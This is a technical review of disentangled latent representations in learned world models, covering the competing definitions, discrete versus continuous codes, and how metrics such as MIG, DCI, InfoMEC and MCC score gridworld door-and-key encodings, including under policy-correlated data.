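# Disentangled latent states in learned world models: definitions, metrics and the evidence on discrete codes

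## What it means for a world model's latent state to be disentangled

A world model is a machine-learning system that encodes observations of an environment into a compact internal state and predicts how that state changes when an agent acts. When trials in the real environment would be slow or costly, an agent can plan with the model or practise inside its predictions. The internal state, or latent state, is a vector of numbers or a set of discrete codes, and each component is called a latent.

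A latent state is disentangled when separate latents, or separate groups of latents, carry separate factors of the environment. A factor is a variable that can change on its own, such as an object's position or whether a door is open. A network can predict well without disentanglement, even with every factor spread over every latent. Disentanglement is easy to confuse with being able to read a factor out of the latent state, or with good performance by the model or its agent.

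### The parts of a world model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the two indispensable parts as

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t).$$

The encoder $h$ turns the observations $x$ and actions $a$ so far into the latent state $z_t$. The transition model $\hat f$ takes that state and the next action and predicts the next latent state. Many world models add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image, and a reward predictor, which estimates the reward the agent will receive. Among the systems that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare, DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing images and predicting reward, TD-MPC2 predicts reward without reconstructing images, and LeWM does neither. LeWM learns by matching the predicted latent state to the encoder's output for the next observation. Such a model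 needs a further training signal, because an encoder that gave the same vector for every image would make the next latent state trivial to predict.

Definitions of a world model vary beyond this core. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, includes a reward model and a model of the task distribution. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, counts a model as a world model only if its latent state summarises more of the world than the current observation shows, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of actions. An encoder for still images fails the last two conditions, however well it separates colour from shape. This matters because much of the research on disentanglement used still images.

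One example is a six-by-six gridworld, a toy environment of square cells. A wall fills one column except for a gap, which is closed by a locked door. A key lies on the agent's side, and a lamp flickers by itself. The agent can step in four directions, pick up the key from the key's cell, and open the door if it is next to the door and holding the key. Opening the door gives the agent a reward, and afterwards the agent keeps the key and the door stays open. Five factors describe every state: the agent's column $x$ and row $y$, whether it holds the key ($k$), whether the door is open ($d$) and whether the lamp is lit ($l$). The world model receives only pictures of the grid and the agent's actions. If the picture shows the agent beside the door with the key and the action is "open", a good transition model predicts a latent state that decodes to a picture of an open door and for which the reward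 predictor outputs a high reward.

### The definitions in use

The strictest definition pairs each factor with one latent. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, suppose that each image results from the true factors passing through an unknown invertible function, plus noise. In the simplest (Gaussian) case of their definition, a learned latent state is disentangled when every latent equals one factor up to reordering, rescaling and a shift:

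$$\hat z_i = c_i\, s_{\pi(i)} + b_i,$$

where $s$ holds the true factors, $\pi$ reorders them and no $c_i$ is zero. In the gridworld, the third latent might hold $-2x + 5$ and the first might hold $d$. A looser version lets each latent be any invertible function of its factor, so that $x^3$ would do as well as $x$.

Requiring one number per factor is often too strict, since an object may need several numbers for its position and shape. A second family of definitions therefore separates groups of latents. *SPARTAN* (2024) assumes a state divided into parts that each describe one entity, such as an object. *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts latents into four groups by whether the agent can control them and whether they are relevant to reward. In the gridworld, the lamp belongs to the group that is neither controllable nor relevant to reward, while the agent's position, the key and the door all belong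 to the group that is both. The latents within that group may be thoroughly mixed, so a model can separate the four groups completely and still have no part that represents the door alone. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, call such outcomes partial disentanglement and use a graph to record which factors remain mixed with which.

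Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from transformations of the world instead of variables. Their example is an object on a grid that wraps around at the edges. The object can move horizontally, move vertically, or change colour in steps around a colour wheel. Each kind of change leaves the other properties alone, and each forms a group in the mathematical sense: one can chain the changes together and always undo them. The whole set of transformations $G$ is then a product $G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$, here with $n = 3$. Let $f$ map each world state $w$ to its latent state. The latent state is disentangled with respect to that product if two conditions hold. Transforming the world and then encoding must give the same result as encoding first and then applying a matching transformation to the latent state,

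$$g \cdot f(w) = f(g \cdot w),$$

and the latent space must split into subspaces $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$.

The definition of Higgins and colleagues differs from one-to-one recovery in that a subspace may have many dimensions, and its axes may point anywhere within it. Suppose two latents hold $x + y$ and $x - y$, where $x$ is the column and $y$ is the row. One-to-one recovery fails because both latents depend on column and row. Under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, the same latents pass if the chosen product treats position as one group, but fail if it lists columns and rows separately. Some factors must share a subspace. For example, the result of rotating an object about three axes depends on the order of the rotations, so rotations about separate axes do not form such a product.

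Higgins and colleagues also define a linear version, in which each transformation acts on its subspace as a matrix. On a grid of $N$ columns that wraps around, encoding column $x$ as $e^{2\pi i x/N}$ places the columns on a circle, and a step to the right becomes a rotation by one $N$th of a turn. This encoding uses two real numbers per factor. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that position on such a grid needs four dimensions under the linear version, although two numbers suffice to describe it. It also proves that still images are not enough to determine whether a model meets the definition of Higgins and colleagues. A world whose colours change in the order red, green, blue can produce the same set of pictures as one whose order is red, blue, green, so distinguishing them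 requires observing transitions.

The key and the door do not fit this definition well. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that eating a collectible item is not a symmetry, because it may be irreversible, and in the gridworld nothing puts the key back or closes the door. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) gives the exact condition, which is that the agent must be able to take every action in every state and each action must have a single inverse that works from every state. Dean and colleagues computed the structure of several tiny worlds, counting action sequences with the same effects as one element. A two-by-two wraparound grid has four elements, which form a group. Adding one wall, with blocked moves doing nothing, gives 26 elements that do not form a group, because the move that undoes "right" now depends on where the agent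 stands. Another world, with one consumable item, has 64 elements, which also do not form a group. Dean and colleagues extend the definition to such structures, but the original version covers only the agent's free movement and leaves out picking up the key and opening the door, the two events that matter most for the task.

The last definition concerns the transition model. In a factored Markov decision process, a standard formalism for decision problems, each variable's next value depends on the action and on only a few current variables. The dependencies in the gridworld are as follows.

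| Next value of | Current factors it depends on | Does the action matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Column $x$ | $x, y, d$ (walls and the door block steps) | Yes |
| Row $y$ | $x, y$ | Yes |
| Key held $k$ | $x, y, k$ | Yes |
| Door open $d$ | $x, y, k, d$ | Yes |
| Lamp lit $l$ | $l$ | No |

That makes 13 of the 25 possible dependencies among the factors. Standard transition models are dense in that they predict each variable from the action and every current variable, whereas a causal dynamics model keeps only the necessary links (*Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). Even fewer links may apply in particular states, and *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) builds this into its formalism. When the agent is across the room from the door, for example, the door's next value depends only on its present value.

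Separated latents don't guarantee factored dynamics, since a model could give every factor its own latent and still run a dense transition model over them. But entangled latents tend to need denser dynamics. Replacing $k$ and $l$ with the mixed latents $k + l$ and $k - l$ raises the number of dependencies in the table from 13 to 18, because each mixed latent has the links of both the key and the lamp. Lachapelle and colleagues base their method on this tendency.

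### Why the factors are rarely independent

Much of the theory of disentanglement begins with factors that are statistically independent. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, state the usual form,

$$p(s) = \prod_i p(s_i), \qquad x = g(s),$$

where $g$ is the process that turns factors into data. Under this assumption, knowing one factor says nothing about the others. (Independence alone still does not make the factors recoverable, as a later theorem shows.) *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) describes the contrast with Higgins and colleagues compactly: one approach looks for a product of probability distributions, the other for a product of groups.

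Data from an acting agent easily violates the assumption that factors are independent. Suppose the agent holds the key in half of the recorded frames and the door is open in a quarter of them. If the two were independent, one frame in eight would show an open door and an agent without the key. No frame shows this, because the door opens only once the agent holds the key and the agent never drops it. A model whose latents are independent by construction therefore cannot match the data while using one latent for the key and another for the door.

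Pressure to compress also favors merging factors that a researcher wants to keep separate. Only three combinations of key and door occur, in one half, one quarter and one quarter of frames, so an ideal joint code uses an average of 1.5 bits per frame. Separate codes use 1 bit for the key and about 0.81 for the door, or about 1.81 bits in total.

Lachapelle and colleagues assume independence only after conditioning on the past:

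$$p(z^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}) = \prod_i p(z_i^t \mid z^{<t}, a^{<t}).$$

Suppose the lock is stiff. If the agent stands at the closed door with the key and takes the action "open", the door opens with probability 0.9 and the agent still has the key with probability 1. Whether the lamp flickers affects neither probability. The correlation across frames remains, but the shared history explains it.

Another reason to prefer the conditional version is that the set of variables on which a next-state variable depends does not change with the agent's policy or the distribution of states, as *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) shows. A wandering agent seldom finds the key, while a trained one holds it in most frames, so the correlation between key and door changes as the agent learns, but the rule for opening the door does not.

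Conditional independence can also fail. If the model sees only every tenth frame, the agent may try to pick up the key and open the door between two observations, and the door can open only if the pickup succeeds. Independence also fails if the state lists "key held" and "key on the floor" separately, because one chance event changes both. Lachapelle and colleagues assume there are no such effects within a time step. Their 2024 extension of the theory shows that conditional independence alone is not enough for disentanglement. If a position receives independent Gaussian noise of equal variance along two perpendicular axes, the noise is also independent along axes rotated by 45 degrees. They address this by adding sparse dynamics.

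### A readable factor need not be separate

Researchers commonly test what a network represents with a probe, a small model trained to predict a factor from the network's internal activations. If a linear probe succeeds, the factor lies along some direction in the latent space, but that direction can involve many latents.

Suppose two latents of the gridworld model are $z_1 = x + 4k$ and $z_2 = x - 4k$. A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, as $x = (z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $k = (z_1 - z_2)/8$, yet each latent depends on both factors. A latent intervention means changing one latent by hand and observing the decoded result. Raising $z_1$ by 2 while holding $z_2$ fixed moves the agent one column to the right and also gives it a quarter of a key. Giving the agent a key without moving it requires both raising $z_1$ by 4 and lowering $z_2$ by 4.

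Conversely, a linear probe can miss a factor that has its own latent. Suppose a single latent stores columns 0 to 5 as the numbers 3, 0, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The latent encodes only the column, and the code is invertible, so it meets the looser one-to-one definition. But a straight line through those six points explains less than one per cent of the variance in the column, so a linear probe would score close to zero.

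Researchers use three terms for these properties. Modularity is the extent to which each latent carries information about only one factor. Compactness is the extent to which only one latent carries information about each factor. Explicitness is the extent to which a simple function, usually linear, can recover the factors from all the latents together. Higgins and colleagues compare their own definition with all three. It requires modularity, with groups of transformations in place of factors. It does not require compactness, since a subspace may have many dimensions, and it requires linear explicitness only in its linear version. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence of explicitness, but not of modularity or compactness.

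A world model can also predict accurately without having a disentangled latent state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model *faithful* if its latent state preserves the whole environment state and if predicting in latent space gives the same result as encoding the true next state. Their second condition has the same form as the equation of Higgins and colleagues, but it uses ordinary actions in place of symmetries and does not require the latent space to split into parts. A faithful model can therefore have the mixed latents $x + 4k$ and $x - 4k$.

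The same paper shows that the usual measurements can disagree in CartPole, a simulated task in which a controller swings up a pole on a moving cart. Planning used the true simulator, with one component corrupted at a time. When the latent state was the true state and noise was added to the transitions, linear and nonlinear probes both kept a perfect score while reward fell. When the state was also passed through an invertible nonlinear mixing, a linear probe did poorly even at zero noise, while a nonlinear probe still recovered everything. With exact transitions and a noisy encoder, probe scores and reward could stay high while latent prediction collapsed. These constructed cases prove that the measurements can disagree, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in trained models.

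Kim makes a related distinction between a state sufficient for prediction and one sufficient for control. Because the key covers only a few pixels, a latent state that omits it can still predict nearly every pixel of the next image, but the agent cannot use that state to predict whether the door will open. Omitting the lamp makes the reconstruction poor but removes nothing the agent needs for control.

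### What an interpretability researcher gains from each property

Interpretability researchers study what a network's activations represent and how they lead to its outputs. To monitor a factor, they only need it to be linearly readable from the latent state. A researcher can train a linear probe for "door open" on some labelled frames, then watch the probe's output while the model simulates possible futures. Labelling the frames takes real effort, and the researcher has to think of the factor beforehand.

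One-to-one latents are simple to edit and can reveal factors that the researcher did not suspect the model tracked. For example, a researcher can sweep one latent through its range, look at the decoded images and find that it controls the door. Latents separated only into groups allow coarser edits. The researcher can delete everything the agent cannot control and see whether the agent's behaviour changes, but cannot single out one factor, such as the key. With symmetry-based latents, an action affects only a known subspace of the latent state, and in the linear version its effect is a matrix that the researcher can inspect.

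Factored dynamics also help explain why the model made a prediction. If its prediction that a door will open depends on the latent for the key and not on the one for the lamp, the explanation is short. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest extracting a causal graph of an agent's actions, and Hsu and colleagues mention easier debugging and auditing. Both present these uses as hopes for disentangled representations, but their experiments measure how well the factors separate.

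### The forms a latent can take

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the usual starting point for continuous latents. For each image, its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent. The model draws $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$ with standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_j$, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the result. Training minimises

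$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation penalises poor reconstruction. The KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, pulls the encoder's output towards a fixed prior $p(z)$, normally independent standard Gaussians. This prior assumes marginal independence, which leads to the problem with keys and doors described above. In a world model, the transition model's prediction $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ can replace the fixed prior, so that the latents need to be independent only given the past.

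A categorical latent takes one of $K$ unordered values, usually written as a one-hot vector with one entry equal to 1 and the other $K-1$ equal to 0. The encoder outputs a probability for each value, and the model samples one. DreamerV3 uses this form for part of its latent state. A two-valued latent suits the door, which is either open or closed. A categorical latent suits columns less well, because it doesn't represent column 2 as nearer to column 3 than to column 5. However, a linear probe gives each entry its own weight, so it could decode the scrambled column code it failed on earlier if that code were one-hot.

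Vector quantization replaces a continuous vector by the nearest entry of a learned list of vectors, the codebook. The encoder's output may first split into several pieces, each of which goes to its nearest entry in a shared codebook. Scalar quantization rounds each latent separately to one of a few permitted numbers. In the version of Hsu and colleagues, latent $j$ has its own learned list $V_j$:

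$$z_j = \arg\min_{v \in V_j} \big|\hat g^{-1}(x)_j - v\big|,$$

where $\hat g^{-1}$ is the encoder. Two latents with five permitted numbers each give a grid of 25 codes. If training shifts one of those numbers, the five codes that use it all move together. With 25 separate code vectors, each could move alone. Hsu and colleagues argue that this sharing pushes the decoder to give each number one consistent meaning.

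Discreteness alone does not separate factors. The compact joint code from the compression example is a single categorical latent with three values, "no key", "key and closed door", and "key and open door", so it merges whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open into one variable.

Rounding also creates a difficulty in training. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how a small change in the encoder's output would change the loss. A small change before rounding almost always leaves the rounded value where it was, so the derivative is zero and the encoder learns nothing. The straight-through gradient gets around this by treating rounding as if it did nothing on the backward pass. With $z_c$ for the continuous output and $z$ for the rounded one, the program passes the decoder

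$$z_c + \mathrm{StopGradient}(z - z_c),$$

where StopGradient marks a quantity that the program treats as a constant when it computes gradients. The value of this expression is $z$, while its derivative with respect to $z_c$ is 1.

Suppose the permitted numbers are −1, 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.7, which is rounded to 1 before it reaches the decoder. If the gradient at the decoder's input is 0.3 and the step size is 0.5, the update moves the encoder's output to about 0.55, which still rounds to 1. A second such step moves it to 0.40, which rounds to 0. The gradient was wrong at both steps, since the true derivative was zero, but it moved the encoder towards the better code.

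The trick bypasses the codebook, so the codebook gets no gradient from the decoder. Hsu and colleagues add two loss terms from earlier work on vector quantization. One pulls the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the other keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen entry. Categorical latents need no codebook losses. The model passes the sampled one-hot vector forward and sends the gradient back through the probabilities it sampled from.

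## How disentanglement is scored: the metrics on a worked example

To score a latent state, a researcher encodes frames with known factors and measures how the latents relate to the factors. The standard metrics differ in how they measure the link between one factor and one latent, and in how they combine all the links into a single number. Two gridworld factors show most of the differences: whether the door is open, $d$, and whether the agent holds the key, $k$. Suppose at first that all four combinations of door and key are equally common. The agent could never produce the combination of an open door and no key by acting in the gridworld, but a researcher who controls the simulator can set it up directly.

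### Formulas for compactness, modularity and explicitness

Many of the metrics start from mutual information. The entropy $H(s_i)$ of a factor is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 1 for a fair binary factor. The mutual information $I(s_i; z_j)$ is the amount by which knowing latent $z_j$ reduces that uncertainty. Hsu and colleagues divide the second by the first,

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; z_j)}{H(s_i)}, \qquad I(s_i; z_j) = H(s_i) - H(s_i \mid z_j),$$

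so that 1 means the latent determines the factor and 0 means that the latent alone gives no information about it. The values form a table with a row for each of the $n_s$ factors and a column for each of the $n_z$ latents. A compact latent state has one large entry in each row. A modular one has at most one large entry in each column.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, measures compactness. It takes the difference between the largest and second-largest entries in each row and averages over the factors:

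$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \frac{I(s_i; z_{\star}) - I(s_i; z_{\circ})}{H(s_i)},$$

where $z_\star$ and $z_\circ$ are the two latents that share the most information with $s_i$. SAP, short for separated attribute predictability, takes the same kind of gap between prediction scores $S_{ij}$:

$$\mathrm{SAP} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \big(S_{i\star} - S_{i\circ}\big).$$

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020), a review of the metrics, defines $S_{ij}$ as the $R^2$ of a linear regression (the share of variance it explains) if the factor is continuous, and as the balanced accuracy of a decision tree if it is categorical. For a binary factor, a useless latent still has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so a perfect encoding of door and key has a SAP of 1 with $R^2$ but only 0.5 with balanced accuracy.

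Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score works down the columns. For each latent it finds the factor $s_\star$ with which the latent shares the most information, and penalises what the latent shares with the others:

$$\text{modularity}_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \neq \star} I(s_i; z_j)^2}{(n_s - 1)\, I(s_\star; z_j)^2}.$$

The final score is the average over latents. Because the formula squares the information, moderate leakage lowers the score only slightly. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too high in most of their experiments.

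DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, replaces mutual information with the inner workings of a predictor. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the latents together and records $R_{ij}$, the importance of latent $j$ for predicting factor $i$. With a random forest, an average of many decision trees, the importance comes from the splits that use each latent. With a lasso, a linear regression that pushes weights towards zero, it is the size of the weight. Disentanglement, here meaning modularity, is low if a latent's importance is spread over several factors:

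$$D_j = 1 + \sum_i p_{ij}\log_{n_s} p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} R_{i'j}}.$$

The overall $D$ weights each latent by its share of all the importance, so latents that help predict nothing drop out. Completeness, here meaning compactness, applies the same formula along the rows:

$$C_i = 1 + \sum_j q_{ij}\log_{n_z} q_{ij}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{j'} R_{ij'}}.$$

The overall $C$ is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness $I$ is the predictor's accuracy. It measures explicitness, but only loosely if the predictor is a forest, because a forest can recover a factor from complicated combinations of latents.

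Hsu and colleagues proposed InfoMEC to measure the three properties without a forest. InfoM and InfoC use the largest entry's share of its column or row, rescaled so that an even spread gives 0:

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_z}\sum_j \frac{\max_i \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_i \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}} - \frac{1}{n_s}}{1 - \frac{1}{n_s}}, \qquad
\mathrm{InfoC} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \frac{\max_j \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}}{\sum_j \mathrm{NMI}_{ij}} - \frac{1}{n_z}}{1 - \frac{1}{n_z}}.$$

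Before computing either, they remove latents that hardly vary. A share takes every entry into account, whereas a gap ignores everything below second place. InfoE measures explicitness by how much a linear model improves when it can see the latents:

$$\mathrm{InfoE} = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_i \frac{H_{\mathcal V}(s_i \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(s_i \mid z)}{H_{\mathcal V}(s_i \mid \varnothing)}.$$

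Here $H_{\mathcal V}(s_i \mid z)$ is the lowest average prediction loss (negative log-likelihood) a linear model can reach when predicting $s_i$ from all the latents, and $H_{\mathcal V}(s_i \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without them. The model is a logistic regression for discrete factors and an ordinary linear regression for continuous ones. Each continuous factor's term equals $R^2$.

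Work on identifiability, which asks when a model must recover the true factors, usually reports the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It pairs factors with latents one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and averages over the set $P$ of pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \big|\mathrm{corr}(s_i, z_j)\big|.$$

It measures one-to-one recovery, the strictest definition in the previous section. A version that uses rank correlations also accepts latents that are curved functions of their factor, as long as they are always increasing or always decreasing.

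The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are computed from frames that share a factor's value, not from a table of links. For the BetaVAE score, the researcher picks a factor, draws pairs of frames that share its value, averages the absolute differences between their latents, and trains a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from those averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy. For FactorVAE, the researcher draws a batch of frames that share one factor's value and finds the latent that varies least after rescaling. A majority vote then maps that latent to a factor. Both scores are meant to measure modularity, but Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that neither does so reliably. In one of their tests, each latent was an equal mixture of two factors, yet the BetaVAE score was perfect because each factor produced a distinct pattern across the latents. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023)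 reports a similar result for a rotated encoding, which had a BetaVAE score of 0.96 but a FactorVAE score of 0.34 and a MIG of 0.17.

### Four encodings of a door and a key

The following scores assume the four equally likely states and unlimited data. The DCI scores also assume a forest that divides importance evenly between equally useful latents.

| Latents | MIG | DCI $D$ | DCI $C$ | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC | MCC |
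|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$, $k$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-valued code, constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.45 |
| $d$ XOR $k$, $k$ | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 | undefined | 0.5 |
| $d$, $d$, $k$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |

With one latent each, the NMI table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every gap is 1, and so is every share.

The second encoding has a categorical latent with a separate value for each combination of door and key, plus a latent that never changes. The code determines both factors and the constant determines neither, so each row of the table is $(1, 0)$ and

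$$\mathrm{MIG} = \tfrac12\left[(1-0) + (1-0)\right] = 1.$$

The factors are completely merged, yet MIG is perfect, because it never looks at whether both factors have chosen the same latent. InfoM does look. After the constant is removed, one column remains with the entries 1 and 1, so the largest entry's share is one half and

$$\mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\tfrac12 - \tfrac12}{1 - \tfrac12} = 0.$$

InfoC is then computed over only one latent and comes out as $0/0$. The other scores depend on how the researcher represents the code. If it is one-hot, a linear probe recovers both factors and InfoE is 1. If it is the single number $2d + k$, the probe can still recover the door with a threshold between 1 and 2, but the key alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 along the line, so no single threshold separates its values. The best logistic regression removes only about 15 per cent of the uncertainty about the key,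 and InfoE drops to 0.58. The MCC of 0.45 in the table also uses $2d + k$ and counts the constant latent's correlation as zero.

In the third encoding, the first latent is 1 when exactly one of $d$ and $k$ is 1 (the exclusive or, XOR). On its own it carries no information about either factor. The door, for example, is open half the time whether this latent is 0 or 1. The door's row in the table is therefore $(0, 0)$ and the key's is $(0, 1)$, so MIG is $\tfrac12(0 + 1) = 0.5$. The two latents together determine the door's state, but no linear probe can recover it, because the door is open at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and closed at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no straight line separates those pairs. InfoM is undefined because the XOR latent's column contains only zeros. A random forest can predict the door's state by splitting on one latent and then the other, so DCI's informativeness is 1, while InfoE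 is 0.5. The BetaVAE score is also 1, because a linear classifier can separate the case where the key is held fixed, in which the key latent doesn't differ between frames, from the case where the door is held fixed, in which both latents differ half the time.

The last encoding stores the door twice. Every latent still carries only one factor, so InfoM is 1. The door's row is $(1, 1, 0)$, with a gap of 0, and MIG falls to 0.5. The door's largest entry has half of its row and the key's has all of its row, so

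$$\mathrm{InfoC} = \frac{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + 1\right) - \tfrac13}{1 - \tfrac13} = 0.625.$$

The duplicated door and the XOR encoding have the same MIG, although the duplication does little harm to an interpretability researcher and the XOR encoding hides the door from every pairwise measure. For this sort of reason, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the properties separately, and for each factor. They also rank modularity above compactness, since many factors need more than one number. For an angle encoded as its cosine and sine, they obtained a MIG of 0.0 and a random-forest $D$ of 1.0. The linear version of Higgins and colleagues' definition stores a wraparound column in this way.

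### Scoring frames that a policy has gathered

An agent that explores the gridworld can reach only three of the four states: no key and a closed door, key and a closed door, and key and an open door. Suppose these are equally common in the evaluation frames and that the encoding is perfect, with one latent for the door and one for the key. The agent has the key in two thirds of frames and the door is open in one third, so the two factors have the same entropy:

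$$H(k) = H(d) = -\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 - \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

Three equally likely states have a joint entropy of $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The factors themselves therefore share

$$I(k; d) = 0.918 + 0.918 - 1.585 \approx 0.252 \text{ bits},$$

or 0.274 after dividing by 0.918. Since each latent is a copy of its factor, the door latent carries this much information about the key, and vice versa. The scores become

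$$\mathrm{MIG} = 1 - 0.274 \approx 0.73, \qquad \mathrm{InfoM} = \frac{\frac{1}{1 + 0.274} - \frac12}{1 - \frac12} \approx 0.57.$$

Only the frames have changed, so the encoder is as good as before. InfoE and MCC stay at 1, and Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity falls only to 0.92 because of the squaring. The merged four-valued code, of which only three values now occur, still has a MIG of 1, so MIG ranks it above the perfect code on these frames.

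Other policies give other scores for the same perfect encoding.

| Share of frames: no key / key, door closed / door open | MIG | InfoM |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 (an agent that rarely finds the key) | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 (an agent that soon opens the door) | 0.53 | 0.36 |

Scoring a world model repeatedly during training, each time on the agent's latest frames, would give different scores even if the encoder never changed. Two models trained with different agents can be compared only if both are scored on the same frames. A low MIG or InfoM on frames collected by an agent may mean that the latent state mixes factors, or that the factors are correlated in the environment, for example because doors need keys.

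MCC has the opposite problem. Take the mixed latents $2k + d$ and $k + 2d$. If the factors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, each latent's correlation with its main factor is

$$\frac{2 + \rho}{\sqrt{5 + 4\rho}}.$$

This is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.94 for the three equally likely states (where $\rho = 0.5$) and 0.99 at $\rho = 0.9$. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) derive more generally that the MCC of a linearly mixed encoding approaches 1 as the factors become strongly correlated. In their simulations with constructed encodings, these falsely high scores reached 0.97. $D$ separated mixed from unmixed encodings better, but fell to near zero for mixtures that had lost no information. $R^2$ didn't depend on the correlation, but it can't distinguish a linear mixture from separate latents.

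One remedy is to score on different frames from those used in training. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains on correlated data and evaluates on uncorrelated test sets. In the gridworld, this requires a simulator that can produce impossible states, such as an open door and an agent without the key. The encoder never saw these states in training, so a poor score could reflect unfamiliar input. By contrast, *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that its method's DCI score fell from about 0.84 to about 0.80 when pairs of factors became correlated. That drop could come from a change in the model, in the metric, or in both.

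Another remedy is to allow latents as much overlap as the factors themselves have. The Oracle Impurity Score, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses for models that predict named concepts, compares the relations among learned concepts with those among the true ones. It would not penalize the perfect encoding of door and key, because its latents share the same 0.252 bits that the factors share. As a partial remedy for any metric, a researcher can score the true factors as if they were latents and report the result next to the model's score. This wouldn't fix MIG, because the merged code would score higher than the true factors, whose score is supposed to be the maximum.

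In principle, conditioning on the door's state gives a cleaner test. Someone who already knows whether the door is open learns nothing more about the key from a latent that encodes only the door, whatever the policy. If the three states are equally likely, they learn a further two thirds of a bit about the key from the merged code. Joshi and colleagues include one metric based on conditional independence, T-MEX, in their evaluation suite, but their main results concern MCC, DCI and $R^2$, which they found to be the most commonly used.

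### Bins, trees and too few frames

The scores in the worked example assumed known probabilities. With real latents, researchers have to estimate them, and for continuous latents they usually divide each latent's range into bins and count the samples in each. Suppose the door latent is −0.01 when the door is closed and 0.01 when it is open, but 5 in one unusual frame. Ten bins of equal width would put both ordinary values in the first bin, and the estimated information about the door would be close to zero. Carbonneau and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they stretched a perfect encoding with a smooth, increasing function. Most samples fell into the middle bins, and many of the metrics dropped even though each latent still determined its factor.

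Hsu and colleagues tried several binning strategies on three continuous models and found that InfoM and InfoC changed drastically with the strategy. They instead use an estimator based on nearest-neighbour distances, and its results hardly depended on the number of neighbours. Discrete latents need no bins, since the researcher can count how often each value occurs with each factor. Comparing discrete with continuous latents under InfoMEC therefore also compares two estimators.

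Counting has its own bias when a latent has many values. Suppose a code has 512 equally common values and is independent of a fair binary factor. With 1,000 frames, each value occurs about twice, and often both occurrences happen to go with the same value of the factor, so the code appears to share about 0.4 bits with the factor. With 10,000 frames, the number Hsu and colleagues use, the error is about 0.04 bits.

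DCI needs no bins, but its scores depend on the predictor. If a factor is spread over ten latents, a tree limited to a single split uses only one of them, so the encoding looks compact although the prediction is poor. Hsu and colleagues found DCI highly sensitive to the maximum depth of the trees, and they warn that $D$ and $C$ are easily overestimated unless the depth is chosen for predictive accuracy. Trees that overfit produce the opposite error, because they assign importance to latents that only match noise. With a lasso as the predictor, Carbonneau and colleagues obtained $D$ and $C$ above 0.3 for pure noise. They also obtained a perfect $C$ for duplicated latents, because the lasso ignored the copies. They still judged DCI with a random forest the best all-round metric, though it took the most computing time.

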